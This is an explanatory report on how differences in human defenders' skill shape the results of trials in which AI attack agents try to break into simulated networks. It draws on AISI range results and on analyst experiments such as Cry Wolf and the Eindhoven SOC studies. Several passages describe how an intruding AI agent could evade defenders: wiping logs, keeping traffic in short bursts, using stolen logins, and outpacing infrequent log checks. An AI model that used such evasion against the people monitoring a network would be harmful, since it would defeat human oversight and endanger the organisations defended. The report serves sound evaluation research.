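# How differences in human cyber defender skill affect the results of AI intrusion trials

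## How a human defender enters the result of an AI intrusion trial

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network, after which the intruder usually steals data, takes over machines or disrupts their work. Researchers now test whether AI systems can carry one out. An AI attack agent is an AI system that plans and carries out an intrusion with little or no human direction. Most tests place the agent on a cyber range, a simulated network made for practice or measurement. In a live trial, people defend the network while the agent attacks it. Security staff call the defenders the blue team and the attackers the red team. In an ordinary organisation, a security operations centre (SOC) watches for intrusions and responds to them.

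The result of a live trial depends on both the AI agent and the human defenders. If the agent takes over the network, the agent may be good or the defenders may be slow, and the score from a single run against one team isn't enough to tell which. This matters more when defenders vary widely in skill.

### Ranges with nobody on guard

Until recently this problem rarely arose, because the main tests had no defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, began with capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists the challenges' poor representation of defensive monitoring as one reason for building more realistic cyber ranges.

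Later ranges were larger but undefended. In April 2026 AISI ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview through "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The range had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. By May a later version of the model had finished the range in six of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reported that result, described the institute's ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks" in which the attacker already had initial access. It said the evidence could not show how these capabilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems,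 and that AISI planned to add active defences. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* still listed active defenders, defensive tooling and alert penalties as missing.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has automated defences but no human defenders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. The agent had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator account in the fictional company's research domain. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*; the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended,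 and AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse. The network ran automated endpoint protection, software on each machine that blocks or flags suspicious behaviour. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that it had no SOC, and that neither people nor an AI system responded to incidents. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results give no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

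Other evaluators have also moved towards harder targets. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes FrontierCyber, a benchmark built by the security lab Irregular that tests models against real phones, databases and live networks with their sandboxing, authentication and network boundaries in place. These defences are technical, and the score still depends on how far the model gets towards a goal.

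Separate results from the same lab suggest that a model can get better at attacking without getting better at hiding. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on individual tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation (100% average success against 85%) and in network attack simulation (100% against 94%), but the two were about level on evasion (52% and 51%). If that pattern holds on networks with human defenders, a live trial could show a smaller gap between two models than an undefended range does. It could also show a larger gap, because a model that works faster gives defenders less time to notice it.

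### One intrusion, step by step

Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2009), in *Supporting intrusion detection work practice*, interviewed eleven people who do intrusion detection, met two user groups, followed a mailing list for a year and surveyed 54 analysts. They divide the work into monitoring, triage, analysis and response, and illustrate it with a case about an analyst named Marcus, which combines events their interviewees described. The case is much older than AI attack agents, but the defender's side of it applies well enough to a trial in which an agent tries to copy data off the company's email server.

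The agent gets in through a known flaw in the server. A patch exists but nobody has installed it, so a more diligent administrator would have closed this route before the run began. Once inside, the agent sends files to an outside machine by FTP, deletes two hours of entries from the server's log, and stops the server from sending copies of the log to a second machine. These actions leave traces: a connection, a stream of outgoing packets, and a gap in the log where there should be some activity.

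Whether a trace becomes an alert depends on earlier human choices. An intrusion detection system (IDS) raises an alert when network traffic matches a signature, which is a pattern of a known attack. Staff decide which signatures to switch on. One analyst in the study tried every signature that came with a new version of Snort, a common open-source IDS, and got two and a half million alerts in a couple of hours. His organisation now runs a very limited set, partly because of its hardware and partly because of the number of alerts, and he admits that this is not how the job should be done. Another analyst removed only the signatures for software that his organisation does not run, which is much safer. The same action by the same agent can therefore raise an alert on one network but not on another. In Marcus's company, the break-in raises an alert but the theft does not, because the firewall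 rules generally allow outgoing FTP so that employees can fetch files from clients. If a blue team configures its own network before a trial, its choices partly determine the result.

Someone then has to read the alerts or logs, and analysts differ in how often they do. Some analysts in the study kept a console of live alerts in view all day. Several did not have time for this and read the logs once or twice a day, typically on arrival and before going home. In the Zero Energy runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. If an analyst checked the logs at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., a run of that length that began just after the afternoon check would end before the morning one. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours, and a run that long would span at least three checks whenever it started. Both models solved every completed run on the undefended range, but their results might differ against this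 analyst. The difference in speed might matter less against one who watches the console continuously.

Marcus arrives to 38 automated alerts. He begins alert triage, deciding which are real attacks and which to pass on or dismiss. He immediately dismisses several, including web-server attacks on a machine he knows has no web server. He judges two to be potentially severe and starts with the more recent one, an attack on the email server. He doesn't get to the other, an FTP server alert with an overseas source, until that afternoon. An analyst who sorted by country of origin might have started with the overseas alert, which turned out to be harmless, while the email server kept leaking data.

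Marcus can do this quickly because he helped configure the email server and knows the rest of the network. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises the findings of Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015), who found that general expertise helps defenders detect attacks, but that knowledge of the specific network does more to make their decisions accurate. So a trial that puts skilled defenders on an unfamiliar range probably understates how well they would defend their own networks.

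Marcus cannot tell from the alert alone whether the attack is real, because the company leaves the targeted port open for traveling staff. He captures the server's traffic and reads it for twenty minutes before he understands that files are going to a machine he has never seen. A hastier analyst might have unplugged the server at once, which would have prevented twenty minutes of data theft here but would have cut off the company's email for nothing if the alert had been false. A more trusting analyst might have dismissed the alert because the port is meant to be open, leaving the agent with unlimited time.

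Marcus needs other people to carry out the response. He phones Dave, who runs the firewall and is half asleep, and Dave blocks the outside address. The traffic stops within minutes. Marcus treats the block as a temporary measure, because the attacker can probably return from another address. After examining the logs, he asks Jane, the network operator on duty, to pull the server's cable. If Dave hadn't answered, the theft would have continued even though Marcus had judged everything correctly. An agent that retried from a new address within seconds could have continued the theft before Jane pulled the cable. The trial would then have recorded a failure by the defenders, although the same response worked against a slower attacker.

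### What a trial records

The simplest outcome measure is *objectives reached*, which records whether the agent got what it was sent for, or how many of a set list of steps it completed. It suits undefended ranges but leaves out a lot when people are defending. Marcus's attacker, for example, had copied some data before the block. A trial with a yes-or-no objective would score that run as a full success or a full failure, depending on which file was the target.

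*Time to detection* runs from the start of the intrusion until a defender recognises it. *Time to containment* runs from the same start until the attacker can do no further harm. Both depend on when the organisers start the clock. The alert on the email server fired a few minutes before Marcus came in, so starting the clock at the alert gives a short detection time. If the two-hour gap in the log marks the attacker's earlier activity, starting it at the first hostile action gives a much longer one. Time to containment also depends on whether the organisers stop the clock at the firewall block or the pulled cable.

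An intrusion that nobody notices has no detection time. If the organisers leave such intrusions out of the average, a team that detects one attack in ten, after five minutes, has an average detection time of five minutes. Detection times therefore mean little without the share of attacks detected.

Three proportions are the main measures of how a defender judges single alerts or events. *Sensitivity*, or the hit rate, is the share of real attacks that the defender recognises. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that the defender wrongly calls attacks. *Precision* is the share of events the defender calls attacks that really are attacks. The literature also uses "false-alarm rate" in a second sense, and *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* uses it to mean the share of an alarm system's alarms that are false. An analyst working with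 a system that has a false-alarm rate of 86% in that sense can still have a false-alarm rate of 10% in the sense used here.

Precision varies with the mix of events even when the analyst's skill stays the same. In the controlled experiment, median precision was 80% among participants whose list of alarms was half false and 33% among those whose list was 86% false. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. To compare two blue teams on precision, organisers would have to give both the same proportion of harmless activity.

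### Telling attacks apart, and being willing to call them

An analyst can have a high hit rate because they distinguish attacks from harmless events well or because they call nearly everything an attack. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two. It assumes that every event seems hostile to the analyst to some degree, that real attacks seem more hostile on average than harmless events, and that the impressions from each group form overlapping bell curves. The analyst calls an event an attack when the impression passes a personal threshold. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the analyst tells attacks from harmless events, regardless of the threshold.

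d′ is the z-score of the hit rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate, where a z-score is a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose analyst A recognises 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 40% of harmless events. The z-scores are 1.28 and −0.25, so d′ is about 1.5. Analyst B recognises 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless events, which gives z-scores of 0.52 and −1.28 and a d′ of about 1.8. B is better at telling attacks from harmless events, even though B catches fewer attacks.

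The model predicts that B would do better than A whenever their thresholds led them to catch the same share of attacks or wrongly flag the same share of harmless events. If B became suspicious enough to catch 90% of attacks, B would wrongly flag about 30% of harmless events, against A's 40%. If A became less suspicious and wrongly flagged only 10% of harmless events, A would catch about 60% of attacks, against B's 70%.

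Real alert queues consist mostly of false alarms, with estimates as high as 99%. With 1,000 alerts of which ten are real attacks, the two analysts would on average produce these results:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks recognised (of 10) | 9 | 7 |
| Harmless events flagged (of 990) | 396 | 99 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| d′ | about 1.5 | about 1.8 |

Whether A or B makes the attack agent look weaker depends on how the organisers build the trial. If the network carries little besides the agent's activity, A's false alarms do no harm, A catches more, and the agent scores worse against A. With a realistic amount of ordinary traffic, somebody has to follow up 405 alerts from A and 106 from B. At ten minutes each, A's alerts take more than 67 hours and B's take less than 18. The agent may then finish its job before anyone follows up A's extra catches.

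Signal detection theory is of limited use in live trials because calculating a false-alarm rate requires a count of the harmless events that the analyst could have flagged. Researchers can count these in a list of alerts, but nobody can say how many separate harmless events took place on a running network in an afternoon. The theory also assumes bell curves, and d′ changes with the analyst's threshold when harmless events vary more than attacks do. It works best for experiments in which many people judge the same list of alerts.

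### Four sources of spread

If organisers ran the same agent twenty times against human defenders, the results would vary. Some of the variation would come from the agent. Mythos Preview, for example, finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts with no defender. The rest would come from the defenders, in four ways that call for different remedies.

*Between-defender variance* is the variation in average performance from one defender to another. In the controlled experiment, individual sensitivity ranged widely, from 0.29 to 1.00, but this range probably exaggerates the stable differences between people. Each participant worked through their list only once, and the lowest score was two hits out of seven, from the group whose list held only seven real attacks. Most participants were also recruited through university computing courses and mailing lists, so a working SOC might show a narrower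 spread.

*Within-defender variance* is the variation in one person's or one team's results from run to run. A defender might start late in one run, for example, or investigate a different alert first. Organisers can average out this variation by repeating the trial with the same defender, but they need more defenders to reduce the risk that the result reflects an unusually strong or weak recruit.

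The skill of a team's members does not fully predict how the team performs. Marcus's result depended on Dave answering the telephone, on Jane being on duty, and on Marcus knowing whom to call. Two teams of equally able analysts can get different results if, in one of them, the person who sees the odd traffic never speaks to the person who controls the firewall. When a team defends together, the trial yields one result for the whole team, so a blue team of five counts as one defender in the comparison, even if the organisers carefully measured each member's skill.

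The last source is the *defender-by-attacker interaction*, the part of a result that arises because a particular defender does better or worse against a particular attacker. Suppose one analyst always checks logs for gaps and another pays more attention to unusual logins. They might do equally well over many attacks, but the first will do better against an agent that wipes logs, and the second will do better against one that signs in with stolen passwords and leaves the logs alone. A trial of those two agents with only the first analyst on duty would rank the agent that uses stolen passwords higher, and the ranking could reverse with only the second analyst. More runs with the same analyst would make either ranking look more reliable without bringing it closer to how the agents would fare against defenders in general.

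## Analysts judging the same alerts

Researchers can measure how far defenders differ by giving many people the same list of alerts and scoring their answers. Everyone faces the same attacks, so differences between the scores can't come from the attacker. However, the method covers only alert triage, since the attacks don't react to the analyst and nobody has to contain them.

### The Cry Wolf experiment

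Cry Wolf is a web application that imitates the alert screen of an intrusion detection system. William Roden, who worked as a security analyst at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, built it for his master's thesis. He and his adviser, Lucas Layman, reported the results in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*.

Participants played a junior analyst who decides which alerts a senior colleague should investigate. Every alert was for "impossible travel", meaning somebody had logged in from two cities in less time than the journey seemed to require. The screen listed the cities, the successful and failed logins from each, the type of internet provider, the time between logins, and the likelihood that the user had a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

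*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) gives examples of a real alarm and a false one. Logins from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart, both through ordinary telecom providers and with no sign of a VPN, are a real alarm. Logins from Miami and London less than an hour apart are a false one if the Miami login came over a mobile network, because a traveller's phone may connect through its home network first. Participants could look up such exceptions in a playbook, along with typical travel times and a level of concern for each city.

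After five practice alerts, participants marked 50 alerts "escalate" or "don't escalate". They received no feedback, and nobody told them how many alerts were real. One group's list held 25 real attacks and 25 false alarms, a false-alarm rate (the share of alerts that are false) of 50%. The other group's list held seven real attacks and 43 false alarms, or 86%. Everyone in a group judged the same alerts in random order. The researchers excluded one of the 52 participants for failing an attention check, which left 25 in the 50% group and 26 in the 86% group.

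Median precision fell from 80% in the 50% group to 33% in the 86% group. This is a drop of 47 percentage points, or nearly 60% in relative terms, although the paper describes it as 47% lower. The median time to finish rose by 40%, from 13.4 to 18.8 minutes. Median sensitivity was 83% in the 50% group and 86% in the other, not a significant difference.

Precision fell mostly because the 86% group's list had more false alarms and fewer attacks. The published averages imply that the 50% group escalated about 28% of false alarms and the 86% group about 23%. If the 50% group had judged the 86% group's list at its own rates, it would have escalated about 5.5 of the seven attacks and 12 of the 43 false alarms, for a precision of 31%. The averages also give a d′, a measure of how well participants told attacks from false alarms, of about 1.4 for the 50% group and 1.2 for the 86% group. So the extra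 false alarms created more wasted work for the senior analyst, but they don't seem to have made participants much worse at recognizing attacks.

Some of the extra time in the 86% group may reflect who was in it. The paper describes the assignment to groups as random, but Roden (2019) explains in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* that he put all 20 students from one class into the 50% group by mistake and used the remaining participants to balance the numbers. Most of the volunteers from outside class ended up in the 86% group. Volunteers averaged 23.6 minutes, which implies about 15 minutes for the students who took part through their courses.

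Other experiments suggest that the share of real attacks among the items people judge can affect how well they detect them. Roden describes a study by Sawyer and Hancock in which 30 people each judged 300 emails, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. The rarer the attacks were, the worse people were at detecting them. Layman and Roden suggest that sensitivity may suffer only when real attacks are very rare, which would explain why they saw no significant loss when attacks made up 14% of the list. They also cite an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which participants who had trained on lists with 52% real attacks later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms on the same test than participants who had trained on lists with 12%. If that holds for professionals, a blue team's practice material could change its result in a live trial.

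### How far individuals differed

Performance varied widely within both groups. The table's last column shows the chance that a randomly chosen participant from the 50% group did better than a randomly chosen one from the 86% group, with ties counted as half. The percentages follow from the rank tests in the paper.

| | 50% group: mean (standard deviation), range | 86% group: mean (standard deviation), range | 50% participant does better |
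|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.78 (0.19), 0.31–1.00 | 0.69 (0.25), 0.29–1.00 | 63% of pairs |
| Precision | 0.80 (0.12), 0.58–1.00 | 0.42 (0.27), 0.09–1.00 | 85% of pairs |
| Minutes taken | 14.0 (3.5), 8.0–21.8 | 19.3 (5.6), 11.2–31.1 | 78% of pairs |

The group means for sensitivity differ by 0.09, less than half the standard deviation within either group. The gap in time is larger than the standard deviation in the 50% group and slightly smaller than that in the 86% group. But the slowest participant in each group took nearly three times as long as the fastest, while the group medians differed by only 40%. Only precision clearly varies more between the groups than between individuals, and most of that difference comes from the mix of alerts.

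Some of the spread in scores is due to chance. If everyone in the 50% group had the same 78% chance of recognising each of 25 attacks, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.08. In the 86% group, with seven attacks and a 69% chance, it would be about 0.17. Subtracting these chance variances from the observed variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.17 in the 50% group and 0.18 in the 86% group. The wider spread in the 86% group therefore comes mainly from its shorter list of attacks, and the underlying differences between people were about the same in both groups.

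Those differences may reflect effort as much as skill. The paper describes both courses used for recruitment as computer security courses, but according to Roden one of them taught web page development. The two courses supplied 41 of the 52 participants, who could take part for extra credit. Roden classed only two people as having cyber security experience. Everyone in the fastest quarter came from these courses, and Roden suspected that several participants had rushed. When he removed the fastest quarter, the rest of the 50% group had similar sensitivity, apart from one outlier.

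Analysts' scores also depend on which alerts the answer key counts as real attacks. The thesis and the later paper use the same participants' decisions from the same experiment, but Roden counted 25 of the 73 alerts in the full set as real attacks in the thesis, and he and Layman counted 30 in the paper. For the 86% group, this raised the number of real attacks from two to seven. Under the older key, the 26 people in the group missed one attack between them, for a mean sensitivity of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Under the newer key, the mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.25. Roden had concluded in the thesis that frequent false alarms make analysts more sensitive, but this finding disappeared in the paper.

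Organisers of a live trial have a better answer key, because they can record what the attack agent did. They still have to decide which of the agent's traces a competent defender should have recognised. For example, an unusual login by the agent might look exactly like an employee's, and counting a failure to flag it as a miss would make cautious analysts look worse than they are.

The choice of alerts also affects how large the differences between people appear. Roden and Layman measured this with a discrimination index. They took the seven participants with the most correct answers in each group and the seven with the fewest, counted how many in each set of seven had judged a given alert correctly, and divided the difference by seven. An index of 1 means that all the strong performers and none of the weak ones got the alert right. The index exceeded 0.4, the usual standard for a useful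 test question, for 24 of the 50 alerts in the 50% group and 27 of the 50 in the 86% group. Another 13 alerts in the 50% group and 17 in the 86% group were too easy to separate people well. The lowest index in each group was −0.29, meaning that two more weak performers than strong ones had answered correctly. Some of these values are probably noise, because each set had only seven people.

The same participants would have looked nearly alike if the alerts had been easy. Similarly, in a live trial, if an AI attack agent is so noisy that every blue team catches it, or so quiet that none does, the teams will look equally skilled even when they aren't. Defender skill affects the result most when the attack is moderately hard to catch.

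Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for sensitivity when attacks are rare. In the group where 86% of alerts were false alarms, participants averaged 76% correct. Someone who dismissed all 50 alerts would have scored 86% and caught no attacks.

Roden based the alerts in Cry Wolf on alerts from his university's systems, added random variation, and chose fields that he used at work. But participants saw all the evidence on one screen and took about 16 to 21 seconds on average to decide. They couldn't search the logs, look for related alerts or ask the user to confirm their location. The experiment leaves out most of the choices that might distinguish one working analyst from another.

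### Junior analysts in a commercial SOC

*'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) gave ten junior analysts at the Eindhoven Security Hub, a commercial SOC, much more to work with. The analysts were students from a university security programme who had just joined as interns. They used a copy of the SOC's own system, with network logs and the usual online lookup tools, and the researchers budgeted about ten minutes per alert.

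The researchers took 178 alerts from a real customer network with more than 1,500 machines. Because real attacks are rare, they produced another 22 alerts by replaying recorded traffic from ten malware attacks, with the addresses changed to fit the network. They divided the 200 alerts into ten batches of 20. Each analyst marked every alert in four batches as "interesting", meaning worth escalating, or "not interesting".

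Five analysts worked as usual. The other five followed a structured investigation procedure that the researchers had developed with three senior analysts. The procedure has 13 steps in four stages. The analyst first assesses the alert's relevance, including how specific the signature is and whether the customer's agreement covers the affected machine. The analyst then checks how often the same alert has fired before and what other alerts surround it. The third stage covers the logs, the traffic and the behaviour of the targeted machine. In the last stage, the analyst looks for evidence about the attack itself, including whether it succeeded. The procedure lists what to look at but sets no thresholds for deciding.

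A senior analyst supplied the correct answers for 50 of the 200 alerts, including all those from the replayed attacks. Accuracy on these 50 was 82% without the procedure and 92% with it. The whole improvement came from attack alerts, as analysts recognised 66% of them without the procedure and 89% with it. Both groups correctly dismissed 95% of the harmless alerts. Sensitivity (d′) was about 2.0 without the procedure and 2.8 with it, so the analysts who used it weren't simply escalating more freely.

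Individual results varied a lot more in the group without the procedure. Each analyst in one group judged the same four batches as a counterpart in the other, which allows a direct comparison:

| Real attacks recognised, with the procedure | Real attacks recognised, same batches, without it |
|---|---|
| 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

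Two analysts without the procedure did exactly as well as their counterparts with it, and the other three did much worse. The procedure may bring weak analysts up to the level of strong ones. If so, organisers could reduce variance between defenders in a live trial by giving every blue team the same procedure. But the trial would then test the agent only against defenders who follow that procedure, and many real SOCs have nothing like it.

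The other explanation is that the group without the procedure happened to include three weaker analysts. The researchers assigned the first five recruits to the procedure and the next five to the usual way of working, rather than assigning them at random. Their main analysis treats each judgment as a separate observation and finds a significant effect (p = 0.035). They report that a model that allowed for differences between analysts gave similar estimates, but five people per group are too few to estimate those differences well. If each analyst counts as one observation, the ten-point difference in accuracy has a standard error of about four points, and a simple t-test gives p ≈ 0.07. The procedure probably helps, but the evidence is weaker than 200 scored judgments would suggest. A trial in which two attack agents each face a different group of five defenders would have the same weakness.

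Kersten and colleagues also tested whether accuracy depended on the individual analyst and found no significant effect (p = 0.365). The data are compatible with both no real differences and large ones, because each analyst's score rests on 20 alerts, of which only eight to eleven were real attacks. If all five analysts without the procedure had the same 66% chance of recognising an attack, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, compared with the observed 21.

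The analysts' written reasons help explain some of the errors. One analyst dismissed an alert about a machine communicating with an attacker's server because the exchange contained only ten packets, below a supposed minimum of 50. The SOC had no such rule for this type of alert, and the researchers later learned that the number came from a different problem, repeated password guessing. Two other analysts dismissed a real malware alert partly because alerts of that kind had usually been false before. Some analysts who followed the procedure also suspected a false alarm, but they checked the surrounding alerts, found a related attack and escalated.

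Analysts repeat mistakes like these. An analyst who believes in the 50-packet rule will probably miss every attack that communicates in short bursts, but catch noisier ones as reliably as anyone else. An AI agent that keeps its traffic small would repeatedly beat this analyst, for reasons largely unrelated to general skill. This is a plausible cause of defender-by-attacker interaction, although the experiment did not measure it.

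Analysts often disagreed about the same alert. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.45 without the procedure and 0.52 with it, but the difference was not significant.

### Different routes to a verdict

*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) examined how junior analysts at the same SOC reach their verdicts. Five analysts with about three months' experience there each investigated 80 alerts while thinking aloud. The 200 alerts had the same composition as those in the 2023 experiment, and two analysts investigated each one. The researchers recorded which of the structured procedure's four kinds of evidence each analyst collected, and in what order.

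Analysts looked at logs and other context in 97% of investigations. They collected evidence about the attack itself in 58%, about the alert's relevance in 53%, and about related alerts in 48%. They took a median of eight actions to investigate real attacks, twice as many as for harmless alerts. They investigated real attacks more thoroughly in most respects, but still considered related alerts in only half of these cases. An analyst who judges each alert separately might dismiss every alert from an AI agent whose individual steps look harmless, while one who connects several weak alerts might catch the agent.

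The analysts differed widely in the order in which they worked. Two often examined the evidence in roughly the order of the structured procedure, without being asked to. Two others moved back and forth between steps. In a single investigation, one of these two switched eight times between opening logs and checking whether outside addresses were malicious, partly because the analyst had opened the wrong log. Another analyst began investigating a simple scan alert by checking whether the targeted machine had responded, hoping to dismiss the alert quickly.

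A quick check of this kind is often sensible. The study can't show which style is better because the researchers measured process, not accuracy. Orderly analysts may catch more attacks, or their work may only be easier to follow. The study does support the conclusion that people with similar education and the same training and tools don't converge on one way of working within three months.

About a year later, the researchers gave four new analysts a support tool that displays the four kinds of evidence and prepares some of the searches. These analysts carried out 36 investigations of 18 alerts from the earlier set. They checked the alert's relevance every time, considered related alerts in 89% of cases, and needed fewer actions for real attacks than the earlier group. The tool seems to make investigations more alike, but it is still unclear whether it makes verdicts more accurate. The two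 groups also consisted of different people working in different years.

The claim that junior analysts differ greatly in accuracy is older than these experiments. The 2023 paper cites Yen and colleagues (2014) and Zhong and colleagues (2015) for it. Roden describes the 2015 study as an analysis of how 30 professionals and doctoral students traced network activity, and Kersten and colleagues report that it found analysts use different strategies. Neither summary includes an accuracy figure, so the 2015 study, as summarised, is better evidence that analysts work differently than that they perform differently. The scores from Cry Wolf and from the ten Eindhoven analysts are more direct evidence of differences in accuracy, though the samples are small.

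### One administrator on five networks

In *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator*, Sommestad and Hunstad (2013) had five computer networks attacked over four days. They compared the raw alarms from an IDS with the alarms that remained after one system administrator had reviewed them. The review significantly increased precision without significantly reducing the probability of detecting an attack.

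This is a fair comparison of the IDS with and without its user, because both sets of alarms came from the same attacks on the same networks. It shows that a person can remove many false alarms without an obvious loss of real ones. The test was also closer to a live trial than one that uses a prepared list of alerts. But an administrator who only filters alarms can't find an attack that the IDS missed, so the probability of detection could only stay the same or fall. A fall that is not statistically significant may still be real, particularly if there are few attacks.

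Results from one administrator, even over five networks and four days, can't show how much administrators differ. In Cry Wolf, sensitivity in the 50% group had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points after allowing for chance. If administrators varied that much, two chosen at random would differ by about 19 points on average. Professionals may well vary less than those participants, but a second administrator could still have discarded enough real alarms to reverse the conclusion about detection.

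### Whether good analysts stay good

An analyst's score helps predict the result of a live trial only if the analyst would score similarly on other attacks. The intraclass correlation measures this consistency as the share of total variance that comes from stable differences between defenders. It runs from 0, when a defender's past results do not help predict the next one, to 1, when each defender always gets the same result. Estimating it requires at least two scores for each defender, preferably on different alerts and different days. None of these experiments reports an estimate.

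Cry Wolf comes closest to showing that people perform consistently across alerts. About half of its alerts separated strong from weak performers well, so people who did well on some alerts tended to do well on others. This is partly a result of how the index of separation is calculated, since each alert counts towards the total score that decides who is strong. The alerts were also all of one type, and participants judged them in one sitting. The full set contains eight false alarms caused by mobile phones, and someone who had forgotten the playbook's note about phones could get several of them wrong for that reason. Their low score would look like a general lack of skill, but they might do better on malware alerts.

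The Eindhoven analysts each judged four batches, but the published scores combine all four. Separate scores for each batch would not help much, because the 22 attack alerts were spread over ten batches. An analyst typically saw only two or three real attacks in a batch, so a single mistake could lower the score for that batch by a third or a half.

Researchers could use longer lists of alerts to test whether analysts' rankings are stable. Roden and Layman have published their alerts and analysis scripts online as *Cry Wolf simulated events*, so another team could reuse them and add a second list with a different type of attack. With 25 real attacks on each list, luck would still move a typical score by about eight percentage points, which is small enough for differences of the size found in the 50% group to show. If the same people scored highest on both lists, organisers of a live trial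 could use a short alert test to match their blue teams in advance. If the order changed, they would have to test defenders on attacks much closer to those the AI agent will use.

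## Experience, certificates and aptitude tests as predictors of performance

Testing every defender on realistic attacks is expensive, so organisers might prefer a cheaper measure, such as years of experience, certificates or a short aptitude test. Researchers usually describe how well such a measure predicts performance with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. The square of r is the share of the variance in performance that the measure accounts for, so a measure with r = 0.5 accounts for 25%.

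### Attention tests and sixteen analysts

Cole (2021) reports a much higher figure in *Investigating Cyber Performance*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University. Two measures, which she calls spatial attention and flexibility, predicted 53 to 60% of the variance in analysts' scores on a simulated detection task. If that held for defenders in general, organisers could account for more than half of the differences between them with less than an hour of computer tests.

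Cole recruited 17 people on the Purdue campus in the summer of 2020 and lost one person's data. The other 16 had between one and ten years of experience using an IDS. Some were probably students with IDS experience rather than full-time analysts, although Cole describes them as actual network analysts. Seven were aged 18 to 25, and her recruitment emails went to students and professors as well as the university's IT department.

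The participants took three cognitive tests. In the Attention Network Test, they saw a row of five arrows and pressed a button to show which way the middle one pointed. On some trials, an asterisk appeared first, showing either where the arrows would appear or only that they were about to appear. The *orienting* score is the difference in response time between these two conditions. The *alerting* score compares trials with and without a warning, and the *executive* score compares trials where the outer arrows pointed the opposite way from the middle one with trials where all five pointed the same way.

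A digit-span test measured working memory. Participants repeated sequences of numbers forwards and then backwards, and the sequences grew longer after each correct answer. In the third test, they usually judged whether a digit was odd or even, but sometimes had to switch to judging whether it was greater or less than five. Cole used the response time on these switches to measure flexibility.

For the detection task, Cole used the Cyber Intruder Alert Testbed, an Air Force simulator that resembles commercial IDS software. Participants practiced for five minutes, then marked 40 alerts "threat" or "no threat" with no time limit. They could look up the attack's signature, the captured traffic and a list of machines on the network. An alert was a threat only if every element of the signature matched the evidence. Cole had shortened the simulator's original list of 90 alerts, which left only two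 real attacks.

Participants classified between 38% and 95% of the alerts correctly, with an average of 69%. The two best predictors of accuracy were orienting (r = −0.65) and response time when switching (r = −0.62). In Cole's linear regression using both predictors, an orienting score 10 milliseconds higher went with accuracy about six percentage points lower, and a switching time 100 milliseconds longer went with accuracy about four points lower.

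The model accounted for 60% of the variance among the 15 participants with complete data, or 53% after adjusting for the number of predictors. The margin of error is much wider than the gap between these two figures. For orienting alone, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.23 to −0.87, so orienting could account for anywhere from 5% to 75% of the variance.

### How a small sample inflates the figure

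A regression fits chance patterns in a sample along with any real relationship. On average, predictors that have nothing to do with performance account for a share of the variance equal to the number of predictors divided by one less than the number of people. With 15 people, two such predictors account for 14% of the variance on average, nine account for 64%, and 14 fit the data perfectly.

Cole chose two of the nine cognitive scores in her correlation table for the model because they correlated strongly with accuracy. The adjusted figure corrects for the two she used but not for the seven she left out. If all nine had been noise, the best pair would typically have accounted for roughly a third of the variance. She also examined error rates from the switching test, which didn't correlate with accuracy, so she had more than nine candidates.

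The test scores may still be related to performance. Cole correlated the nine scores with accuracy, hit rate, false-alarm rate and how often participants used the simulator's tools. Ten of the 36 correlations were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two. However, three of the ten are near-duplicates, because accuracy and false-alarm rate were almost perfectly negatively correlated in this task (r = −0.997).

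The correlation is also suspiciously large given how noisy the orienting score is. In the test's original validation, people's orienting scores on two occasions correlated at only 0.61. Noise in a predictor weakens its correlations, so an observed correlation of 0.65 would imply a true one of about 0.84, or higher if the 40-alert task was also a noisy measure of performance. A correlation that strong between differences of a few milliseconds in an arrow task and the ability to judge network alerts is hard to believe.

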